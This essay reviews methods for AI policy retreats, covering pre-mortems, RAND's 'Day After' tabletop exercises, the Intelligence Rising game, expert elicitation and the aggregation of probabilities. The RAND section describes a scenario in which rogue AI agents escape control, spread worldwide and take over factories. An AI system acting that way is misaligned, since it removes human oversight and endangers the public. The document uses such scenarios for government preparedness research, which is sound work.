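A pre-mortem is a way to criticise a plan before anyone carries it out. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The facilitator describes the plan and then announces that it has failed, for example by saying, "It is December 2029. The hospitals have switched off their AI systems, and the health minister has resigned. What happened?" Everyone spends five minutes writing down reasons for the failure, participants take turns reading them out, and the people who own the plan say what they will change. An official who would not tell her minister that the plan is bad can say why it failed in the story, because the facilitator has asked everyone to.

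In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events in invented situations, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain. Whether it was in the past made little difference in itself. The researchers could not measure whether the reasons were correct, because an invented event has no true cause. Consultants often say that pre-mortems make people 30% better at identifying why things go wrong, and Klein's article attributes this to the study, but the study does not support the claim in that form.

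The study does support having the facilitator tell the group that the plan definitely fails, instead of asking what might go wrong. Whether the group imagines looking back from 2029 or forward to it probably matters much less.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested pre-mortems by having people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the planners are overconfident, as they often are, but this result doesn't show that the less confident people judged the plan more accurately.

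### Asking for opportunities

Suppose an AI system for sorting emergency patients would prevent 300 deaths a year and cause 20. A group asked only "What could go wrong?" will record the 20 deaths, and a minister who reads its report may reasonably ban the system.

AI retreats are prone to focusing on risks over opportunities. Many of the guests work on security or safety, and some scenario sets leave out good outcomes on purpose, as GO-Science did in 2023. A convener who wants to hear about opportunities needs at least one scenario that contains some. The facilitator should also give opportunities as much time and as many cards as risks, and have half the tables start with opportunities so that they don't always come last, when people are tired.

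Guests tend to describe opportunities more vaguely than risks. An official can't act on a statement like "AI will transform healthcare." A card with the same four questions about a risk on one side and an opportunity on the other gets guests to be equally specific about both.

| Question | Risk | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Who gets hurt? | Who gains, and does anyone lose? |
| How does it happen? | What has to go wrong first? | What has to be in place first? |
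| When must we act? | What would be the earliest warning sign? | When would it be too late to benefit? |
| What is the trade-off? | What benefits would prevention cost us? | What would we lose by waiting two years? |

After the group answers these questions, the vague card might read: "By 2029, AI could read routine scans overnight in rural hospitals that have no radiologist after 6 p.m., if the ministry decides by 2027 who is liable for mistakes." Somebody could then ask the ministry whether 2027 is realistic.

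The pre-mortem also works in reverse. The facilitator tells the group that by 2031 hospital waiting times have halved, and asks what the government did in 2027 to make that happen. The answers will often be dull, such as better patient records or faster procurement, but they are worth having because dull preparations are easy to leave out of a discussion about AI.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

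These procedures collect what guests think, while a tabletop exercise makes them take decisions, which can expose problems that nobody wrote on a card. For instance, officials may agree that the government should shut down dangerous robots, but find out that nobody knows how only when they try to give the order.

RAND developed its "Day After" method in the 1990s for nuclear crises and has adapted it for artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) justifies this by arguing that the effects of such AI are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. The paper argues that the government is more likely to respond to one crisis after another, so it should prepare for crises.

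An exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In the usual version, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Each player represents the interests of a post, such as secretary of state, without having to imitate whoever holds it. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and anything not described in it stays as it is today.

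The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions, and the facilitator leads them through their aims, their options and what they will recommend to the president. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players go through the same steps again and reconsider their earlier advice. Some groups then discuss what the government could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the questions on which decisions depended, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished somebody had written.

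In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

RAND ran this exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players in every run wanted a faster way to trace such attacks. They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible,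 such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The players were mostly not officials.

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. But the fourth group, all current and former officials, shared the main concerns of the other three, so those concerns are less likely to have come only from the analysts.

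*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a longer series about biological threats, with ten exercises and 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

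The three European sessions of 2026 came closest to using real decision-makers, with senior officials as players. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

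Some of what Shamir and colleagues report would be hard to get from a written survey. The players spent time arguing over whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They were reluctant to act against a company that the state had funded, since that meant admitting their own failure. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer told them. They also saw an opportunity to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to pay for lasting reforms.

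### Intelligence Rising

RAND's players deal with a single crisis, while players of Intelligence Rising compete over years of imagined time to build the most advanced AI. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing the game in 2018. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. It can keep some of its choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

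*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its findings come from the game's three senior facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. Much as in the 90-minute session above, each facilitator wrote down answers alone, and then a colleague who had not run any of the games led them through grouping the notes.

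In the games, companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. The American and Chinese teams usually formed rival blocs with their own companies, and a bloc that was losing often attacked the leader near the end. A few games had an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but players often broke it in secret. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. In nearly every game, the facilitator offered teams the option to delay the final, most powerful AI. An imminent safety concern never led a team to take that option, even though many players were themselves worried about AI safety.

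That last result is striking, but a team may gain nothing by waiting, because the game is about to end. Other results come partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. In most games, companies did race ahead of governments. The games can therefore show how players cope with these conditions, but they are weak evidence that the real world works this way.

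The players' assumptions also affect the results. Chinese teams usually behaved consistently and took safety seriously, while American policy often became erratic after an election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican. But most players came from Europe and North America. The facilitators noticed that many were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. These patterns may reflect how such players see Beijing and Washington more than how either government would act.

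The records are also incomplete, because the facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. Much of the evidence is therefore what three people remember from up to four years of play. They discussed the game with one another throughout, so their memories are less independent. The paper acknowledges nearly all of these weaknesses.

### What repeated runs can show

Repeating an exercise helps to separate what one group happened to say from what most groups say, and it brings up rarer ideas. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, all four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. According to Smith and colleagues, players in only one group pointed out that the rogue AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need for it. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing this problem, the chance that at least one does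 is 68% over four runs and 94% over ten.

Repeating an exercise also repeats any flaws in its scenario. All ten groups in the biological series faced a pandemic that had already started, so it was natural for them to want early warning. If the scenario had begun with the theft of an AI model, the same 119 people might have put computer security first. Their agreement is good evidence of what people want in that situation, but very little evidence of how likely the situation is or whether early warning deserves more money than something else.

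The choice of players also affects the advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried most about safety preferred an understanding with China. The exercise showed where the players disagreed, but inviting more people of either kind would have changed the advice.

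Real ministers would also have to deal with voters, exhaustion and people dying. A player can recommend shutting down the power grid without facing the consequences.

The designers have answered these objections. RAND had run its nine scenarios 52 times in all when Girven, who works on the exercises there, said that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues add that the short format lets them involve many kinds of people, which helps when nobody knows whose experience will matter. They do not claim that their list of capabilities is complete. These answers are fair but limited. A government can learn that it has no plan for shutting down infected robots without believing that a robot insurgency is likely. But it cannot prepare for everything, and to choose what to prepare for, it needs some idea of how likely each threat is, which the exercises don't provide.

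*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) makes a bolder argument, citing research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong on forecasting decisions in real conflicts. People who only imagined themselves in the other side's position did little better than chance. Groups that acted out the roles and argued with each other were right about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often. So role players can sometimes predict what the real decision-makers will do. But these conflicts had already happened, with a few known parties and a short list of possible decisions, whereas the designers of an exercise about rogue AI have to invent the conflict.

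Exercises can also influence the scenarios that other people use. AI 2027, a widely read story about very rapid AI progress, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Retreat participants who read such a scenario and then play a similar game should not treat the two as independent evidence.

RAND's future runs could produce stronger results. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players a capability that earlier groups asked for, such as a quick way to trace the attack, to see whether it helps. Suppose RAND ran eight exercises and gave the capability to four groups chosen at random. If only those four cooperated with China, the probability of getting that split by chance would be 1 in 70. The scenario would have to stay the same in all eight exercises, whereas RAND made small changes between the four Robot Insurgency runs to sharpen the discussion.

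In a two-hour exercise with twelve players, each has less than ten minutes to speak once the briefings are taken out, and the group is as likely as any other to talk about what everyone already knows. Even a convener with time for only one run could get a better record by having players privately write on cards, before each discussion, whom they blame and what they would do. Comparing cards from before and after the exercise would show whether it changed anyone's mind.

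The organisers could also divide the briefing among the participants, as Stasser and Titus did with the information about their candidates. They might tell only the energy secretary that two power stations can still run without computers, then check whether that fact appears in the advice to the president. This test would give a clear answer by the end of the afternoon, which most questions in these exercises do not.

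## Asking experts for probabilities

A government that has to choose which crises to prepare for needs probabilities, but many scenario teams refuse to give them.

GO-Science leaves likelihoods out of its 2026 report, and its general case for scenarios suggests why. It argues that policymakers face "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities cannot remove this uncertainty. The report's five scenarios also overlap, and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, so it may be impossible to say in 2030 which one came true.

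Millett describes a more traditional view, that managers should treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each, rather than rely on extrapolating trends. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, questions the widespread use of probability for thinking about the future, in both scenario planning and expert surveys.

Forecasters object that planners who get no probabilities will supply their own without stating them. Suppose a department declines to spend £20 million on a measure that would prevent a £200 million loss in one scenario. If it is trying to keep average costs down, it is acting as if that scenario were less than 10% likely. Treating scenarios as equally likely is also a forecast, and an odd one. A team with five scenarios would give each a 20% chance, but splitting its superintelligence scenario into two variants would, without any change in the world,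 raise the chance of superintelligence to 33%.

A retreat can largely avoid the dispute by asking for forecasts of defined events instead of probabilities for whole scenarios.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises planners to debate precise probabilities less and concentrate on plausible, serious scenarios for which preparation is lacking, as defence planners do with a war over Taiwan. This advice is useful for deciding whether to have a plan at all, but less useful to a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on one.

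### How stories inflate probabilities

People who have just spent a day working through a vivid scenario are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. The classic evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the "conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur that year. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric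 mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Guests at a retreat are in the same position, because they read a story with causes in it and rarely see the outcome on its own. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to estimate how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher figure raises their final estimate. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but call them potentially "highly misleading" as the main way to assess probabilities.

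Suppose a briefing describes a scenario with three steps: a leading AI model leaks, a criminal group removes its safeguards, and the group uses it to shut down a port. Each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, so a listener may find each one plausible. But the chance that all three happen is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The scenario fails at the first step 30% of the time, at the second 21% and at the third 15%.

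Criminals might also shut down a port without the leaked model, so the total chance that they shut one down is higher than 34%. If they do so in a tenth of the cases where the scenario doesn't happen, the total is about 41%, which is the figure an official responsible for ports needs.

According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support this. They asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only about 25% made this mistake. A facilitator could therefore ask, "Out of 100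 futures that start from today, in how many does this happen?" For a one-off event, the 100 futures are imaginary, so the benefit may be smaller.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a broader explanation. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. The judged probability of a description H against an alternative A is

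P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s is the support, or weight of evidence, that comes to mind for each. Breaking a description into specific possibilities usually increases its support, because it reminds people of things they had forgotten or overlooked.

Suppose four futures are equally likely, exactly one will happen, and each has a support of 2 when described. A guest asked about the first should compare its 2 with a total of 6 for the other three, which gives 2 / (2 + 6) = 25%. But if the guest thinks of the other three only as "anything else" and gives them a combined support of 4, the answer becomes 2 / (2 + 4) = 33%. If the same thing happens with each future, the four answers add up to 133%.

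Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each about one of four outcomes, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
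| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these has to happen, so the total should have been 100%. Each group had only about 13 doctors, but even the lower end of the confidence interval for the total was 134%. When the researchers gave medical students just two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, found that scenario exercises can cause the same problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists to imagine in detail how several mutually exclusive futures for Canada and Japan could come about. This raised the sum of the probabilities they gave those futures above 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas, usually the better forecasters, were more affected than those who saw everything through one theory. This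 is a problem for retreats, which try to invite open-minded people and then ask them to imagine many futures.

Collecting guests' estimates before they read anything guards against anchoring, and it helps here too. Guests should also see all the competing outcomes side by side, with a running total. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. In another of their experiments, listing three more possible diagnoses raised the total probability that doctors gave to everything beyond the first two from 50% to 69%. If a retreat describes an AI disaster in four pages, it should give the futures without a disaster more than a single line saying "none of the above".

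### A procedure for a retreat

The main methods of elicitation share most of these steps:

1. Write a question that somebody will be able to settle. "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" is too vague. A better version is, "Will the national statistics office report graduate unemployment above 10% for any two consecutive quarters before 31 December 2029?"
2. Collect private first estimates, with a sentence or two of reasons. Asking for the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then the best guess makes people consider both directions before they settle on a number.
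3. Show everyone the full set of answers and reasons, without names.
4. Discuss the biggest differences. An earlier AI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), explains that the aim is to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and prompt critical thinking, without forcing agreement.
5. Collect private second estimates, which may be the same as the first.
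6. Combine them by a rule chosen in advance.

If each question gets two minutes for first estimates, eight for discussion and one for revision, eight questions take 88 minutes and twenty take more than three and a half hours. The convener therefore has to choose the questions carefully.

Small changes in how a question is defined and framed can affect the results more than all the later steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, different framings can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

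The same RAND report recommends conditional questions. A minister who hears that the chance of a disaster is 20% learns little about whether a particular policy would help. The convener can ask for two probabilities of the disaster, one assuming the government adopts the policy and one assuming it does not. Guests may disagree about the level of risk and still agree that the policy would halve it.

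Some conveners ask experts for scores, which are easier to give than probabilities. In 2023 the OECD asked its expert group to score 131 possible risks, benefits and solutions from 0 to 10, first for importance and then for how much governments could do about them. It also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item, to find subjects worth discussing. This is a sensible way to set an agenda, but the definition of importance combined the size of an impact with its probability, so an expert could give an 8 to either a minor harm likely to affect many people or an unlikely catastrophe.

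### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. They never need to meet, and the anonymity protects junior participants from pressure from senior ones. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on the method's accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of people's first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many of the participants were students answering general knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists thinking about 2030.

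Experts' answers usually move closer together over successive rounds, perhaps because people learn something or because they don't want to stand out. A convener should therefore publish the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a live discussion between two private rounds, making it the closest match to a retreat. For quantities, such as the number of attacks a year, experts also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. Organisers can then convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose one expert's best guess is 20 attacks, with a range of 10 to 30 and 50% confidence. A common rule stretches each side by 80/50 to get an 80% range, here 4 to 36. Anca Hanea and colleagues tried the protocol in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence and reported in 2017 that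 estimates generally improved after discussion. Because the discussion reveals who holds which view, guests may still revise their estimates towards those of a minister in the room.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is designed to produce one agreed answer. Experts first write down their own ranges and midpoints, and the facilitator turns these into probability curves and shows them to everyone. After discussing the differences, the group agrees on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after hearing them all. Nobody has to give up their own opinion, which makes agreement easier. SHELF suits a small group with a skilled facilitator and one important quantity to estimate, such as the number of jobs lost by 2030. But few studies have directly tested its accuracy, and a single curve can hide a disagreement that the minister ought to know about.

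### Cooke's model: weighting experts by a test

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert's estimate equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not.

For each test question, an expert gives three figures. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers should therefore fall into the four resulting bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If pᵢ are these expected shares and sᵢ the actual shares over N questions, the model calculates

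D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The calibration score is the approximate probability, from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The model multiplies this by a second score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

Here are three invented experts who answer 20 questions with equally narrow ranges:

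| Expert | Answers in each band | Calibration score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.0 | 91% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 9% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | About 0% |

Expert B is only moderately overconfident, with six answers outside the 90% range instead of the expected two, but gets about a tenth of Expert A's weight. A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) had a similar result. It used eight experts, 20 test questions and weights chosen to optimise performance, and almost all the weight went to one or two experts. If a retreat uses this method with 30 guests, its results may mostly reflect the opinions of two of them.

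In two of the simulation's settings, weighting by performance still gave error scores on new questions 17% and 19% lower than equal weighting did. The real-world evidence is more mixed. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study when the researchers scored them on the same questions they had used to set the weights. On questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated.

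Weighting experts by their scores on a short test is risky. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of AI models answering exam questions. With five test questions per subject, the panels got 85.85% right, slightly below the 86.52% achieved with a rival method called global weighting. With 50 test questions per subject, Cooke's weights did better, at 87.42% against 86.78%. Human experts at a retreat will not have time to answer that many.

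The bigger difficulty for AI policy is finding good test questions. Organisers can ask about figures that are about to be published, such as the share of firms using AI in the next official survey, but estimating this year's adoption accurately is weak evidence of good judgement about 2030. The answers may also be related, so if AI has progressed faster than everyone thought, an expert can get half the questions wrong for that one reason.

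| Method | Do experts talk? | What comes out | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Only through anonymous comments | Pooled estimates and their spread | Large or scattered panels |
| IDEA | Between two private rounds | Pooled estimates and their spread | A retreat of 10 to 30 guests |
| SHELF | Yes, until they agree a result | One agreed probability curve | A few experts and one crucial quantity |
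| Cooke | Not required | A weighted average | Good test questions exist |

For most retreats, IDEA is probably the best choice. A convener can add about ten test questions to show guests how overconfident they are before they answer the real ones, without weighting their answers by their test scores.

### Three ways to combine the same answers

If three guests put the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack on a hospital network by 2029 at 5%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 28% and the median is 20%.

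A third option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three guests' odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them gives 0.0197, and the cube root of that is 0.27. Converting this back into a probability gives 0.27 / 1.27 = 21%.

The three rules react differently when one guest changes their mind.

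| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 60% | 28% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| 5%, 20%, 95% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| 27%, 28%, 30% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

The mean of the experts' probabilities makes sense when they hold rival theories and the convener thinks each theory is equally likely to be right. It also lets a minority's warning affect the result. The median is safer when an expert may have misread the question or be exaggerating to influence policy, but it would not change if the most worried expert went from 60% to 99%.

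The geometric mean of odds suits guests who have different pieces of evidence and are used to giving careful probabilities. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a version that pushes the pooled answer further from 50% was more accurate than the ordinary mean on a large set of geopolitical forecasts. But the geometric mean treats 0.1% as much stronger evidence than 5%, which many officials do not intend when they write "almost zero". If one guest answers exactly 0%, the pooled answer is also 0%.

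The choice of rule can decide the policy. If backup systems for the hospitals would cost A$10 million and prevent a loss of A$40 million in an attack, they are worth buying when the chance of the attack is above 25%. The mean is above 25%, but the results of the other two rules are not. A convener who chooses the rule after seeing the experts' answers can therefore choose the recommendation too.

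The report must include the spread of the estimates as well as the mean. The first and last rows of the table both have a mean of 28%, but in the last row the guests agree, so the government can get on with its decision. In the first row, it should find out why one guest said 60% before spending anything. For a small panel, the report can list every estimate without names, and for a large one it can give the middle half of the answers and the extremes.

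### A Delphi study with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran online in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

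Without new measures, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With pragmatic measures, the estimates for five risks stayed above 10%, and those for all 24 were at least 5%.

In these estimates, "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like privacy and democracy. At US$10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of US$10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on money because it is easier to quantify. So a 12% chance of "catastrophe" might mostly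 be a chance of a financial loss much less severe than a million deaths.

Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But one disaster could count under several headings, and the researchers warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they never asked about the overall chance.

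Saeri and colleagues report means, and say that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. A few people's answers can change such a mean a lot. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and just 34 rated environmental harm. Their mean probability of catastrophe from it was still 12% even with pragmatic measures. If 30 of them had said 3% and four had said 80%, the mean would also have been 12%, but the median would have been 3%. This split is hypothetical, but the researchers have published their data, so anyone can check the real answers.

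The panel's probabilities may also be too high. Only 20% of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. The researchers note that such volunteers may be more concerned than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Judging each risk separately may have inflated the figures further, as it did with the doctors. The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, but it also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns.

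### Nine experts on one kind of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers a much narrower subject and uses the IDEA protocol. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts considered how AI would help criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

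Every question was conditional on the ability of an imaginary AI system, which the researchers described by the hardest task it could solve on a standard cybersecurity test. They asked how likely a particular step of the attack would be to succeed with the system's help, and about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The full model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert would have had to give 50 estimates, with a range, a confidence level and reasons for each. The team left out some factors to reduce the work. After the first private round, experienced forecasters led an online workshop, and the experts then privately revised their answers.

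The experts at the workshop did not have to agree. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the team summarised the first round with medians so that outliers would not dominate. For the final results, it ran thousands of simulated attacks, each time drawing one expert at random and using all of that person's answers. This gives the experts equal weight and preserves their disagreements in the final range.

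Breaking the attack into steps guards against the conjunction fallacy, because the model multiplies the probabilities instead of asking people to judge the likelihood of the whole attack. But small errors in the estimates compound. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it works 33% of the time. If the experts estimate each step five percentage points too high, the model will give 44%.

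The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. They also disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so the estimates are least certain for the systems that governments worry about most.

Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five experts, to see whether it could produce estimates for more kinds of attack. Its probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but it predicted less total harm and gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. As with the simulated panel on Germany's energy transition, one model played every expert, so the narrow ranges give little reason to trust its estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also tests AI models as panels, cites an earlier study in which a model's ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and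 were more positive.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They think the numbers are more useful for helping critics identify which estimate they dispute. An official who thinks the total is too high can work out whether she disputes the number of criminals, their chance of getting into a company's network or the damage they do once inside, and then ask someone to collect data on it.

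## Reporting the retreat and using it in policy

Most officials learn about a retreat from its report, where one paragraph can mix what the guests said, what they had read beforehand and what the writers think. The report on the Ottawa workshop of March 2025 is good for practising telling these apart, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain where its parts come from. The executive summary draws on the discussion and published literature. The long middle part, which contains the scenarios, adapts the background paper that guests received in advance. An appendix summarises the discussion.

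### Auditing the Canadian report

The workshop's "overarching finding" is that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including the possibility that someone develops AGI or superintelligence within five years. A reader can check where this and other claims come from by looking for each one in the middle part and then in the appendix.

| Claim | Middle part | Appendix (discussion) | Likely origin |
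|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for all scenarios, including superintelligence within five years | Yes | Yes, without the five-year date | Background paper, with guests' support |
| The main dangers include misuse, loss of human influence, war, tyranny and rogue AI | Yes, roughly one per scenario | Yes | Background paper |
| Set up an "AI mission office" | No | Yes, from one guest | Discussion |
| Set up incident reporting and protect whistleblowers | Yes, in a list of policies | Yes, with wide support | Probably discussion |
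| Prevent AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable | Only an ability to pause it if necessary | Only agreements against rogue superintelligence | Probably the authors |
| AGI and superintelligence could be one to two years away | No | No | The authors |

The sorting is approximate because the appendix is a summary, and a guest may have proposed preventing AGI without it appearing in the notes. The executive summary does list that idea among those "raised by the workshop participants".

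The middle part also differs slightly from what the guests read. It cites an OECD paper from February 2026, so the report came out at least ten months after the workshop, and the authors updated the text in the meantime. In the "AI Stall" scenario, AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026, but a table elsewhere still describes it as similar to 2025. The guests presumably discussed a world in which progress stopped about a year earlier than in the published version. Conveners can avoid this confusion by publishing the original background paper alongside the report.

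The overarching finding partly reflects the organisers' choices. They deliberately favoured extreme scenarios, and three of the five contain superintelligence. The appendix splits two of those three according to who controls the AI, so five of the seven discussions were about superintelligence. People who spend most of a day discussing what to do about superintelligence will probably conclude that governments should prepare for it. The five-year deadline also comes from the scenarios, which were all set in 2030.

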